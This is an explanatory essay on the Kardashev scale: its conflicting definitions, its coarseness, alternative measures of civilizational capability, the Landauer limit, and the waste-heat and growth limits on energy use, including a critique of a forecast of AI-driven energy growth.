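Gurses reports that the earliest example of this reading Gray could find is from 1994, when Guillermo Lemarchand described Type I as close to contemporary civilization and also as having energy equal to the sunlight falling on the Earth. These descriptions are incompatible, because that sunlight was more than ten thousand times humanity's energy use.

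Gindilis had connected Type I with sunlight 25 years earlier. His chapter in Kaplan explicitly extends Kardashev's Type I to cover every planetary civilization from about the Earth's level up to 10^17 watts, so humanity was already included. He chose that upper limit because it roughly equals the incoming sunlight, and he thought that producing more power than this on a planet would upset its heat balance. The later reading in effect treats the same limit as the minimum for Type I.

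Sagan's 10^16 watts came between these two versions, and Sagan did not explain why he chose it. Gray calls it "very roughly" the sunlight falling on the Earth. In Science Focus' *Kardashev Scale*, the astronomer Jason Wright also equates Type 1.0 with roughly the solar energy that strikes the Earth's surface. The sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere is 17 times Sagan's figure. That is a larger factor than the growth in world energy use since 1900, though astronomers can often ignore a difference of that size.

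| What Type I means | Power (watts) | *K* | Humanity's distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's level in 1964 | 4 × 10^12 | 0.66 | Passed; humanity uses nearly 5 times as much |
| Sagan's round figure | 10^16 | 1.00 | Needs about 530 times its present power |
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.74 × 10^17 | 1.12 | Needs about 9,100 times its present power |

If energy use kept growing by 1.7% a year, as it did in 2025, humanity would reach the sunlight figure about 170 years after reaching Sagan's. A forecast of when humanity will become Type I therefore means little unless it includes the wattage used to define Type I.

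Some writers define the types by abilities as well as power. Nielsen quotes the physicist Michio Kaku, who says that a Type I civilization might control earthquakes, manipulate the weather and build cities on the ocean. Kardashev's paper lists no such abilities, and they don't follow from power output, since a civilization could generate 10^16 watts in fusion reactors and still have no way to stop an earthquake. Nielsen mainly objects that readers can no longer tell whether a writer who mentions Type I means Kardashev's idea or someone else's.

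Type II has a milder version of the same problem, because stars differ in brightness. Ćirković notes that most stars in the Milky Way are dimmer than the Sun. A civilization that captured all the light of a red dwarf a thousand times dimmer than the Sun would meet Kardashev's verbal definition of Type II, which is harnessing the energy of its own star, but its *K* would be only 1.76. Nielsen adds that, on a strict reading, a civilization that produced the same power from some other source would not be Type II at all. Fixed wattages avoid both problems and are more useful for comparing civilizations, though the verbal definitions better describe what a civilization has done with its surroundings.

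### Large changes that barely affect K

Doubling a civilization's power use raises *K* by only about 0.03 at any level, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3 and the formula divides it by 10. Humanity would gain 0.03 by adding another 19 terawatts, and a civilization that used the Sun's whole output would gain the same by adding a second Sun.

| | Power (terawatts) | *K* |
|---|---|---|
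| World in 1800 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| World in 1900 | 1.4 | 0.61 |
| World in 2000 | 13 | 0.71 |
| World in 2025 | 19 | 0.73 |
| Everyone uses as much as the average American in 2018 | 74 | 0.79 |
| Vernon and Dourado's energy superabundance | 330 | 0.85 |
| Sagan's Type 1.0 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

*K* rose by about 0.03 during the nineteenth century, when railways, steamships and the telegraph spread. Energy use has grown roughly thirtyfold since 1800, which raised *K* by 0.15. Gaining the remaining 0.27 to reach Type I would require a further increase of more than five hundredfold. In 2025, energy use grew by 1.7%, or about 10 exajoules, which raised *K* by less than 0.001.

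One advantage of the scale's coarseness is that *K* hardly depends on how statisticians count energy. Ember estimates that two thirds of the world's primary energy is wasted as heat, and counting only the useful third would lower humanity's score from 0.73 to 0.68. The scale is also precise enough for an astronomer who cannot tell whether a distant civilization uses 10^13 watts or 10^26.

The Kardashev scale's coarseness is a serious drawback for questions about post-scarcity. Today's world, in which many people lack enough energy for a decent life, scores 0.73. A world in which everyone had more than four times the energy of the average American would score 0.85. Nearly everything post-scarcity writers hope cheap energy will do for ordinary people would therefore happen within about an eighth of a step, well below Sagan's Type 1.0.

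### Types 0 and IV

Kardashev's 1964 classification runs from Type I to Type III, and others added Types 0 and IV. Sagan saw no place for a Type IV civilization, which "by definition talks only to itself". That is a good reason to leave Type IV out of a scale about communication, but it matters less for a scale that only compares amounts of power.

Gray has since extended the scale in both directions. His Type 0 civilization uses a million watts, about the muscle power of several thousand people. His Type 4 uses 10^46 watts, roughly the power of all the stars in the observable universe, though one estimate of their output is nearer 10^48 watts, which would be Type 4.2. Gray chose a million watts as the zero point partly because he thought a civilization with so little power could not signal to other stars, although by Gindilis's figures it barely could if it put all its power into the transmitter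 and knew exactly where to aim.

Ćirković uses Type 0 differently, for the state of any intelligent community before it develops technology. The two meanings match only roughly. For example, a village of a hundred people whose only source of power is their own bodies would score −0.2 by the formula.

Kardashev later extended his approach without adding types. In *On the Inevitability and the Possible Structures of Supercivilizations* (1985), he described a civilization's activity by the mass of what it has built, the power it consumes and the amount of information it uses. Sagan had already proposed a separate scale for information, which assigns a letter to each factor of ten in the number of bits, and classed humanity as 0.7 H.

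## Is energy use a good measure of what a civilization can do?

Suppose a civilization had the power of a star but no better computer than ENIAC, an American machine of the 1940s that drew 150 kilowatts to do 5,000 additions a second. By the figures in Gurses, if it used all of its 10^26 watts to run copies of ENIAC, it could perform about 3 × 10^25 elementary operations per second. Humanity could do as many by using its present 19 terawatts to run copies of El Capitan, the world's leading supercomputer in 2025. The two civilizations could compute at the same rate, but one would score 2.0 on the Kardashev scale and the other 0.73.

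A more familiar problem is that a wasteful society and an efficient one get the same rank if they use the same power. Computing gives the most extreme example. Switching a vacuum tube took about 0.34 millijoules in 1950, while switching a modern logic gate takes about 0.65 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule), or about 500 billion times less. Two societies that each ran on a terawatt, one with the tubes and one with the gates, would both score 0.60. To match the other's computing, the society with tubes would need 5 × 10^23 watts, which would give it a score of 1.77.

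Humanity's Kardashev score rose only from 0.65 to 0.73 between 1950 and 2025. Greater power use accounts for about 6% of the growth in how much humanity could compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and better machines account for the rest.

Power used to be a better guide to how much arithmetic a civilization could do. Gurses estimates that an operation took 12 joules on an abacus, 2.2 on a mechanical calculator of 1913 and 3.2 on ENIAC, including the operators' food and the losses at the power station. The abacus figure assumes the speed of a 1946 champion, so it is too low for ancient users. ENIAC was far faster than the calculator but used more energy per operation. For nearly two thousand years, humanity's capacity for arithmetic grew mainly because people had more power. Even then, power was a poor guide to other abilities. A scribe in 793 used about 29 joules to write one bit of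 information, and Gutenberg's press used about 0.22.

### Information and small things

Sagan's lettered scale for information was an early remedy for the limits of measuring civilizations by energy alone. The scale starts at A for a million bits, and each later letter means ten times more, so the H he gave humanity stood for ten trillion bits. An efficient society could have the same Kardashev score as a wasteful one but a later letter, because it holds more information for the energy it uses.

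Gray later put the information scale into the same form as *K*, with bits in place of watts. Gurses estimates that humanity now holds about 10^23 bits, which scores 1.7. One bit for every atom in the Earth would score 4.4. Storage is only a rough guide to knowledge, though, because a million copies of a film take up a million times as much space as one copy but add no knowledge.

The British astrophysicist John Barrow instead ranked civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate. He did so partly because rearranging large objects takes huge amounts of energy, and people had found it more economical to work at smaller scales.

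| Barrow's level | What a civilization can manipulate | Barrow's view of humanity in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its own size, as in building and mining | Reached long ago |
| II-minus | Genes | Reached in several respects |
| III-minus | Molecules and chemical bonds | Some ability |
| IV-minus | Single atoms | Only just begun |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | A struggle to maintain |
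| VI-minus | Elementary particles | Not yet |
| Omega-minus | The structure of space and time | Not yet |

These levels reflect abilities that energy use does not measure, such as gene editing, which can treat some diseases that no amount of heat or light would cure. But a level shows only that a civilization can do something, not how much of it. Gurses places humanity at level VI-minus because physicists can set the spin of a single electron in a laboratory. Physicists have also been able to position single atoms since 1990, but no factory builds cars atom by atom.

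### The trouble with adding scales together

Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, combine four measures into a Civilization Development Index:

0.35*K* + 0.25*C* + 0.25*M* + 0.15*N*.

*K* is the Kardashev index. The other terms are logarithms of a civilization's computing capacity (*C*), the mass of everything it has built (*M*) and its population (*N*), each divided by humanity's current value. Those three logarithms are now roughly zero, so humanity scores about 0.26. Jiang and Das intend a score of 1 to correspond to Type I and 2 to Type II. They chose the weights by judgement, giving energy the largest because everything else depends on it.

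Energy has the largest weight in the formula but the smallest effect on the score for the same proportional increase, because *K* is a logarithm divided by ten and the other terms are not. Ten times as much power adds only 0.035 to the index, while ten times as many people add 0.15 and ten times as much computing adds 0.25. A thousandfold increase in computing would raise humanity's score to about 1.0 with no more power, buildings or people. Jiang and Das report that the world's data volume grew about ninetyfold between 2010 and 2025. If computing capacity grew at that rate, humanity would reach a score of 1 in about 23 years, but they expect this to happen around 2271.

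Dividing the other logarithms by ten would correct the imbalance, but the weights would still be a matter of opinion, because physics doesn't determine how many extra people are worth as much as a faster computer.

### Counting operations

Gurses avoids weights by counting only control operations. A control operation puts something with two possible states into a chosen state, whatever state it was in before. A logic gate that overwrites its output performs one. A ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, adds one of 20 possible amino acids at each step, which counts as log2 20, or about 4.3, operations. Boiling a kettle performs none, because it doesn't put the water into a chosen state.

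If a civilization has power *P* and each operation takes energy *ε*, the most operations it can perform per second is

*Ω* = *P*/*ε*.

Humanity has 1.9 × 10^13 watts, and switching a gate takes about 1.5 × 10^−15 joules of primary energy, so *Ω* is about 1.3 × 10^28 per second. To put this on a scale like Kardashev's, Gurses adds an efficiency index, *B*, to *K*:

*B* = log10(*ε*₀/*ε*) / 10.

Here *ε*₀ is 2.6 × 10^−23 joules, the least energy needed to reset a random bit if a civilization releases its heat at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. That is the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills the sky. Real devices use more energy, so their *B* is negative. Humanity's logic gates use nearly eight orders of magnitude more, so their *B* is −0.78.

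| | *K* | *B* | *K* + *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 1950, with ENIAC | 0.65 | −2.31 | −1.66 |
| Humanity in 2025, with El Capitan | 0.73 | −1.04 | −0.31 |
| Humanity in 2025, with single logic gates | 0.73 | −0.78 | −0.05 |
| Type I civilization with today's gates | 1.00 | −0.78 | 0.22 |
| Humanity's present power, with gates at the physical limit at room temperature | 0.73 | −0.20 | 0.52 |

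Reaching Type I with today's logic gates would multiply humanity's capacity for logic operations by about 530, while perfecting the gates without adding any power stations would multiply it by about 520,000. (Both results are calculated from unrounded figures.)

The index measures capacity, and a civilization may use very little of it. Sharma estimates that with 2026 hardware, humanity's whole energy supply could support about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations per second of the kind used in machine learning. The actual figure in 2024 was between 2 × 10^21 and 11 × 10^21. Devoting a tenth of all energy to such computing would therefore increase it about 200 to 1,000 times. Reaching Type I would have roughly the same effect if the share of energy used for this computing stayed the same. Gurses's index also does not account for what the operations are for, so setting a billion bits at random counts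 for as much as setting them to describe a new drug.

### The least energy a bit can take

The limit that anchors this index comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who derived it in 1961. Before a reset, a random bit could be either 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. The bit now has one possible state instead of two, so its entropy, which measures how many states something could be in, has fallen by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall. At least as much must therefore appear somewhere else, usually as heat. An amount of heat *Q* released at temperature *T* carries away entropy *Q*/*T*, so

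*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

At room temperature, this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Experimenters have come close to it by pushing a microscopic bead into one of two wells, and they got closer the more slowly they pushed.

This argument does not depend on what the bit is made of, so using smaller components does not lower the limit. Gurses finds the same limit for a random reset at every Barrow level where such an operation exists. Shrinking the components accounts for around 5 of the 11.7 orders of magnitude saved since 1950, but it brought devices closer to the limit without changing it.

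Today's gates use about 5.7 orders of magnitude more energy than the room-temperature limit, including losses in supplying their electricity. Closing that gap would take 19 doublings of efficiency. Since 2000 the number of computations per joule has doubled about every 2.6 years, and at that pace gates would reach the limit in some 50 years. However, in its roadmap the chip industry expects the energy per switch only to halve between 2023 and 2033. At that pace the same improvement would take nearly two centuries.

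Once a civilization reached the limit, it could perform more resets only by finding more power or a colder place to release its heat. Refrigerating the computer would not help, because running the refrigerator takes at least as much energy as the cold saves. Releasing the heat at the temperature of the sky instead of room temperature would allow about 110 times as many resets, but cold surfaces radiate weakly. To release 10^26 watts at room temperature, a civilization would need a sphere almost as wide as the Earth's orbit. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the sphere's radius would have to be 15,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At the limit, power would therefore again be the main difference between civilizations.

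Efficiency could go on mattering for much longer if engineers can make reversible computing practical. A reversible computer can undo each of its steps, so it does not have to erase anything along the way, and Landauer's limit does not apply to those steps. It would need more components or more time, and it would still have to erase its errors and, eventually, its results.

Some other jobs already take close to the minimum possible energy. Modern desalination plants use only about three times the theoretical minimum, so no invention could get much more than three times as much fresh water from the same energy. A society that wants ten times as much water will need more power. Energy use is a good measure of how much of a job a society can do when the job already takes close to the minimum energy, but a very bad one when it takes half a million times the minimum.

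### Bitcoin as a measure of efficiency

*Kardashev's Conundrum*, a paper by the astronomer S. Gurovich, proposes a simpler correction: dividing the world's energy use by the computing rate of the Bitcoin network. Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared record by calculating enormous numbers of hashes, short codes derived from the block's data, until one meets a set condition. The network's computing rate is measured in hashes per second, so dividing watts by this rate gives joules per hash. Gurovich chose Bitcoin because its computing record is public, hard to forge and always up to date, but accepts that another measure of computing would give a different curve.

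The Bitcoin network calculated about 7 million hashes per second in 2009 and 6.2 × 10^20 in 2024, so the ratio of humanity's total energy use to hashes calculated fell by 14 orders of magnitude in fifteen years. The energy computers used per operation fell by less than 13 orders of magnitude in the three quarters of a century between ENIAC and El Capitan. Bitcoin's ratio fell so fast largely because many more machines joined the network. Since the ratio counts all the energy humanity uses, not just what the miners use, it would almost halve if miners switched on a second set of identical machines, even though no machine had become more efficient.

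Hashing is also a poor measure of useful computation. Specialized mining chips can do hardly anything else, and people buy them when they expect mining to be profitable. The network adjusts the difficulty to keep new blocks about ten minutes apart, so the vast increase in hashing has not made it record blocks any faster. The increase has made the record harder to tamper with, which has some value, but hashing can't be used for other work such as forecasting the weather or designing drugs. If everyone lost interest in Bitcoin, Gurovich's measure would collapse even though laboratories and hospitals would still have the same computers.

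The proposal also has odd consequences at the other end of the scale. It redefines a Type II civilization as one whose energy per hash is close to the Landauer limit for a hash. Because the ratio includes all the energy a civilization uses, reaching Type II would require using nearly all of it for hashing, leaving almost none to grow food. Counting only the miners' energy would solve this problem, but the ratio would then measure the efficiency of one kind of chip.

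### What an astronomer can measure

Ćirković can accept much of this criticism and still defend Kardashev's scale as a guide to what astronomers might detect. Power suits that purpose because a civilization that uses a great deal of energy has to get rid of a great deal of heat, whatever it does with the energy. One Type III civilization would be easier to find than a million like humanity. Ćirković also expects detectability to grow faster than size. A civilization spread over five planetary systems should be easier to notice than five civilizations with one system each, because traffic and messages between the systems might reveal it.

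Gurses's index, *B*, has the serious disadvantage that astronomers might never be able to measure it for another civilization. They could use waste heat to measure the civilization's power, and therefore its *K*, and the temperature at which it releases heat, but not how many operations it performs.

Other replacements have the same weakness. The Hungarian writer Zoltán Galántai suggested ranking civilizations by the disasters they could survive, from those that a local catastrophe would destroy to those that could survive anything. Ćirković replies that nobody could observe this resilience from a distance, and that the most resilient civilizations would have to spread through space, so the ranking would again depend on the resources that Kardashev counted.

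Ćirković allows for exceptions, such as the people in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, who live as software in small, extremely efficient computers. They could carry out great feats of engineering but have no wish to, and they would be almost invisible from another star. Ćirković thinks such cases are too rare and bizarre to matter much in practice, and he finds it striking how few of them anyone has thought of. This is the weakest part of his defence, because astronomers could not easily tell whether societies like Egan's were common.

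### Is more better?

Egan's characters have no use for more power, and a society might choose to live like that. Ivanov, Beamín and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations*, object that searches look for civilizations that share our "more-is-better" philosophy. They suspect that this reflects the physicists and astronomers who began the search, for whom progress meant a bigger accelerator or a stronger transmitter. They add that they are not criticizing Kardashev's 1964 paper, which had a narrower aim.

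Ivanov and colleagues propose classes based on how a civilization deals with its surroundings. A Class 0 civilization uses its surroundings as they are, as most animals do, while Class 1 changes them, for example with clothes and buildings. Class 2 changes itself to fit its surroundings, perhaps by genetic engineering, and Class 3 merges with them by turning dead matter into thinking matter. Ivanov and colleagues plot these classes against Kardashev's types. Biological research takes relatively little energy, so a society could advance a long way through the classes without moving up Kardashev's scale.

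Class 2 illustrates Ivanov and colleagues' point well, since people who could live comfortably in the cold would not need to heat their houses and would be better off while using less energy. Class 3 is a poor illustration because turning the matter of the universe into minds is a very clear case of wanting more. The boundaries between the classes are also vague. Ivanov and colleagues admit that a wristwatch could count as a change to the environment or as a removable implant that improves its owner's sense of time.

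Another answer to "more is better" is to rank societies by how well their members live. One informal proposal keeps Kardashev's three types but redefines them. In a Type I society, nobody goes hungry or dies of a curable disease, and people no longer exploit animals for unnecessary pleasure. A Type II society has also ended involuntary physical and mental illness and most needless animal suffering. In Type III, nothing suffers. A world whose inhabitants felt nothing would qualify as Type III, so the proposal needs to count happiness as well as suffering.

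The human part of its Type I is close to the modest version of post-scarcity, in which everyone's basic needs are met. Meeting those needs depends very little on total power. Humanity already uses more energy than decent living for everyone would require. Two worlds could both score 0.73 on Kardashev's scale even if only one of them had hunger.

Power is the right measure for questions about energy itself, such as how strong a signal a civilization could broadcast, how much waste heat it must give off or how much ice it could melt. How much it could compute also depends on the energy each operation takes, and how much it actually computes depends on the share of its power it spends on computing. What it can make or cure depends largely on knowledge and skill of the kind that Barrow tried to rank. None of these figures shows who benefits. Sharma calculates that a Type I civilization of ten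 billion people could use 1% of its power to give each person, very roughly, as much computing as a human brain performs. That is an average, and a few companies could own nearly all of the computing.

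## How fast could energy use grow, and what would stop it?

Most forecasts of when humanity will reach Type I or Type II rest on one short calculation. If a civilization uses power *P*₀ now and its use grows at a constant rate *r*, then after *t* years it uses

*P* = *P*₀*e*^(*rt*),

where *e* is about 2.718. The time it takes to reach a target is therefore

*t* = ln(target ÷ present) / *r*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula reproduces Kardashev's dates for growth of 1% a year. His Type II needs 10^14 times the power he estimated for humanity, and ln(10^14) ÷ 0.01 is about 3,200 years. His Type III needs 10^25 times as much, which takes about 5,800.

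Starting from today's 19 terawatts, growth of 2% a year would reach the Sun's whole output in about 1,500 years.

| Growth per year | Sagan's Type I (10^16 watts) | All the sunlight reaching the Earth | The Sun's whole output | 100 billion Suns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 years | 910 years | 3,100 years | 5,600 years |
| 2% | 310 years | 460 years | 1,500 years | 2,800 years |
| 3% | 210 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | 1,900 years |

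The time energy use takes to reach a target depends much more on the growth rate than on the size of the target. At 2% a year, a target ten times larger takes only 115 years longer to reach, while halving the rate to 1% doubles the time needed to reach any target.

Exponential growth in energy use would also exhaust enormous stocks of fuel much sooner than constant use would. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate that fusion reactors running on all the deuterium in the oceans, a heavy form of hydrogen, could meet today's energy demand for about 25 billion years, longer than the Sun will last. If energy use grew by 2% a year, the deuterium would last about 1,000 years.

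### What sixty years of data can show

Forecasts of the growth rate have varied widely, partly because forecasters tended to extend recent trends. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed 7% a year, which the data of the time seemed to support (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2025, *Projections of Earth's technosphere*). Energy use now grows by around 2% a year.

*Kardashev's Conundrum* fits two curves to 60 annual values of world energy use, which rose from 4.95 terawatts in 1965 to 20.2 in 2024 (slightly above the Energy Institute's figure). One curve grows by a constant percentage, with a best fit of 2.01% a year. The other is a straight line that adds 0.244 terawatts a year. Each accounts for 98.7% of the variation in the data. Their scores on a standard measure of predictive accuracy differ by 5.5, with a standard error of about 18, so the data give no real reason to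 prefer either.

The exponential curve reaches the Sun's output around the year 3547, while the straight line takes 1.6 × 10^15 years, more than 100,000 times the present age of the universe. The straight line would take some 41,000 years to reach even Sagan's Type I. The two would separate much sooner. Starting from 20.2 terawatts in 2024, the line reaches about 27 terawatts in 2050 and the exponential about 34. A few more decades of data may therefore rule out one of them, but could not show that the other would hold for a thousand years.

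Gurovich goes further and claims that the data falsify Kardashev's figure of 1% a year. Energy use has grown faster than that so far, but Kardashev offered 1% as a conservative average over thousands of years, and in the same paper he quoted a forecast of 3–4% a year for the next sixty years. If growth ran at 2% for the first sixty years, an average of 0.98% over the remaining 3,160 or so would still bring humanity to Type II on his schedule. The data are much stronger evidence against the 3–4% forecast, which covered these decades and implied that energy use would grow six- to tenfold. It grew about fourfold.

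Gurovich also calls the observed growth "sub-exponential", although the paper's own comparison cannot distinguish it from exponential growth. Drops in energy use in years such as 2009 and 2020 don't settle the question either, since a long-run trend can continue despite a few years of decline. Physics gives a better reason to doubt that growth will continue at 2%.

### Why using energy warms the planet

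Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car produces it in its engine, brakes and tyres, and a computer turns practically all its electricity into heat. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, describe the balance with a simple equation:

*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + *Q* = *τσT*⁴.

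The left side is the heat coming in. *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *A* is the fraction the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Sunlight is divided by 4 because the Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts it. Absorbed sunlight therefore averages 238 watts per square metre. *Q* is waste heat from technology. The right side is the heat going out, which rises with the fourth power of the surface temperature *T*. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, *σ*, relates temperature to radiation, and *τ* accounts for the greenhouse effect.

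Waste heat now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 2.7. A fusion plant that emitted no carbon would still produce waste heat. The effect is negligible today, but *Q* will grow exponentially if energy use keeps doing so.

Balbi and Lingam consider two thresholds. Some ecological models suggest that rapid warming of about 6°C could be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Warming of about 42°C would bring the average surface temperature to around 57°C, at which a planet may start to lose its water to space. They start the clock in about 1800, when humanity used roughly 0.7 terawatts, and let energy use grow by 1%, 2% or 3% a year. From this they conclude that a planet could lose habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. Since two of those centuries have already passed, and energy use has grown faster than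 1% a year on average, the time left is shorter. Their equation gives these dates:

| Growth per year | 6°C, from 1800 | 6°C, from now | 42°C, from 1800 | 42°C, from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 960 years | 630 years | 1,180 years | 840 years |
| 2% | 480 years | 320 years | 590 years | 420 years |
| 3% | 320 years | 210 years | 390 years | 280 years |

Warming of 6°C takes about 10^16 watts, which happens to be Sagan's figure for Type I.

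Balbi and Lingam also calculate that a civilization could reach a *K* of 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale before waste heat made its planet uninhabitable. This looks like a mistake. A *K* of 0.9 means 10^15 watts, or about 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is less than greenhouse gases already trap. Their calculation starts with a planet at the cold outer edge of the zone where water can stay liquid, and adds waste heat until the planet is as hot as one at the inner edge. For a star like the Sun, sunlight at the two edges differs by roughly 900 watts per square metre, which their formula converts to a *K* of about 1.17. The formula gives the published range if one enters this difference in multiples of the Earth's sunlight instead of watts per square metre. The dates in the table do not depend on this calculation.

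The physicist Thomas Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, used a similar equation to calculate how long growing energy use would take to heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. At 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century, it would take just over 400 years. Murphy means this to show that growth at the historical rate has to stop within a few centuries, at least on Earth, and says it is not a prediction.

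Waste heat would cause serious trouble well before the oceans boiled. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and beyond some point the warming continues until the oceans evaporate. Abbot and Malani (2025) report in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* that this runaway greenhouse begins in climate models when sunlight becomes 10% to 21% stronger. If waste heat has the same effect as extra sunlight, energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach that point in about 300 years, at between 1.2 and 2.6 × 10^16 watts. The simple equation allows nearly 9 × 10^16 watts before the surface warms by 42°C, which is too high because the equation keeps the greenhouse effect fixed. A civilization that ran on fusion and stayed on a planet like the Earth would therefore be in danger at about Sagan's Type I.

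### Sunlight, fusion and factories in space

Solar power adds less heat than fusion, because most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. The only new heat comes from light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. If a panel reflects a fraction *a* of the light, the new heat for each unit of energy it collects is

(*A* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

For a perfectly black panel, *a* is zero and the result is 0.3, whereas each unit of fusion energy adds a full unit of heat. At 10^16 watts, ideal solar panels would warm the Earth by about 1.8°C, and fusion would warm it by 5.8°C. If energy use grows 2% a year, using solar instead of fusion delays any given amount of warming by about 60 years.

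Real panels lose part of the advantage because they turn only some of the light into electricity. A black panel with an efficiency of 20% adds 1.5 joules of new heat for every joule of electricity. A fusion plant that converted a third of its heat to electricity, as coal plants do, would add three joules. Panels add less heat on dark ground and more on bright desert. Wind turbines and dams use energy from sunlight that the Earth has already absorbed, so they add almost no heat directly, but they probably could not supply a society whose energy use kept growing for centuries.

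The sunlight reaching the ground is also limited. Perfect panels over the entire planet, oceans included, would collect 1.74 × 10^17 watts and make the Earth about 27°C warmer, compared with about 72°C if the same power came from fusion. At 2% growth, humanity would need that much power in 460 years. After that, it could collect more light in space and beam the energy down, but this would heat the Earth as much as getting the same energy from fusion. Abbot and Malani point out that even shading the planet from all sunlight would gain little time. By the simple equation, it would delay the 6°C threshold by about 130 years at 2% growth.

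Moving industry off the Earth changes the problem much more, because the limit applies to heat released on the Earth's surface. A factory in orbit or on Mercury can radiate its heat straight into space, and its surroundings don't have to stay habitable. Abbot and Malani note that Murphy's argument would then no longer apply, even if people stayed on Earth. Balbi and Lingam treat expansion into space as one of three possible outcomes, along with extinction and an end to growth.

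Energy use would have to move off Earth quickly. Suppose energy use on Earth reaches its safe maximum while humanity's total use keeps growing by 2% a year. Within 35 years, half of all energy use would have to take place elsewhere, and within a century about 86%. Making steel on another world and shipping it to Earth would help, because the energy to make it would be used elsewhere. Heating, cooking and travel on Earth could move only if the people who want them moved too. Energy use on Earth would still have a limit, but that limit would no longer apply to the whole civilization.

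### Growth at 15% a year

Nachtrieb and Smith argue that artificial intelligence could bring these limits much closer. They write the time to each limit as *t* = *k*/*r*, where *k* is the logarithm in the threshold formula and *r* is the annual growth rate. They calculate that *k* is 10.0 for the boiling point of water. Electricity demand from AI grew by 15% a year over the five years to 2024. At that rate, the limit would be reached in 10.0/0.15 = 67 years, which they describe as "well within a single human lifetime".

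That calculation starts from the 633 exajoules of energy humanity uses each year and assumes that all of it grows at 15% a year. Only AI's energy use has been growing that fast, and by the paper's own figure AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly a quarter of a percent of all energy. At 15% growth, AI would need about 40 years to use as much energy as the whole world uses now, and the 67 years would start only after that. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post that repeats the 67-year figure, leaves out these 40 years because it treats the starting demand as that of data centres alone.

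A smaller error in the other direction makes the time too long. A *k* of 10.0 requires the Earth's surface to start at 255 kelvin (−18°C), the temperature it would have without a greenhouse effect. The actual average is about 288 kelvin (15°C), so less warming is needed to reach boiling point. Correcting this lowers *k* to 9.3 and the time from 67 years to 62. With both corrections, AI would boil the oceans in about 100 years.

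AI's energy use would still have to grow by 15% a year for the whole century, to more than four million times its starting level. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $9 trillion a year when AI used as much energy as the whole world does today. *The Kelvin Limit* quotes an International Monetary Fund figure of about $209 trillion for world output in 2025. If the world economy grew by 3% a year, AI's electricity bill would exceed world output by about 2100, about 25 years before the oceans boiled. Cutting the price to 1 cent would delay this by only about 13 years. An economy that also grew by 15% a year could pay the bill, so the forecast depends on growth at a rate the world economy has never sustained.

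Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that rising electricity prices, more efficient computers or a shortage of training data could slow AI down. Their more detailed simulation separates AI, growing at 15%, from other energy use, growing at 2%. Their general point still holds with these corrections, since a sector that kept growing this fast would reach planetary limits in about a century, however small it started. But small sectors often grow fast for a while, and five years of growth are weak evidence about the next hundred.

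### The limits of starlight and light speed

Leaving the Earth removes the limit on waste heat at its surface, but stars give off a limited amount of light. Haqq-Misra and colleagues argue that the Kardashev scale makes most sense as a "luminosity limit", the most starlight a civilization could collect within a given region. On this reading, Kardashev's types are upper limits for a planet, a star and a galaxy, and a civilization need not approach them. A civilization also could not turn all the starlight it collected into useful work, because the second law of thermodynamics means that every real process loses some.

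They compare this ceiling with ten scenarios for humanity in 1,000 years, which Haqq-Misra and others had developed earlier from different combinations of politics, economics and technology. Two of the ten use less energy than the world does today. Seven use up to 33 times as much as today, which would require average growth of at most 0.35% a year. One uses about 17,000 times as much, enough to pass Type I, but remains far below Type II even with the resources of the whole solar system. In several scenarios people spread across the solar system without using much more energy than now, so a civilization can expand into space without ranking high on the Kardashev scale.

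These scenarios show what a group of researchers could imagine consistently, and are weak evidence of what is likely. Haqq-Misra and colleagues recognise a possible bias, as all ten scenarios assume that people are still human and that the Earth still has a biosphere. Their formula for the ceiling comes from a line drawn from Type I to a civilization that uses the whole universe, so the maximum energy rises with the 1.5th power of a region's radius. But a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun could collect all the Sun's light, about 8,000 times the maximum the formula gives for that distance. The firm limit is the total light of the stars within reach.

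A civilization might get around even that by using a star's matter as fuel. Over its main lifetime of 10 billion years, the Sun turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light. Haqq-Misra and colleagues discuss hypothetical "stellivores", civilizations that would live by drawing matter from a star onto a dense companion such as a neutron star. But more fuel would do little to prolong exponential growth. Even if humanity could convert the Sun's entire mass to energy, 2% annual growth in energy use would exhaust it in less than 3,000 years.

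Beyond one star, the speed of light sets the pace. Nachtrieb and Smith imagine a civilization that fills a growing sphere and uses all the starlight inside it. Its power is proportional to the volume of the sphere, and therefore to the cube of the radius. For power to grow at a rate *r*, the radius has to grow at a third of that rate. The bigger the sphere is, the faster its edge has to move, and the edge reaches the speed of light, *c*, when the radius is

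3*c*/*r*.

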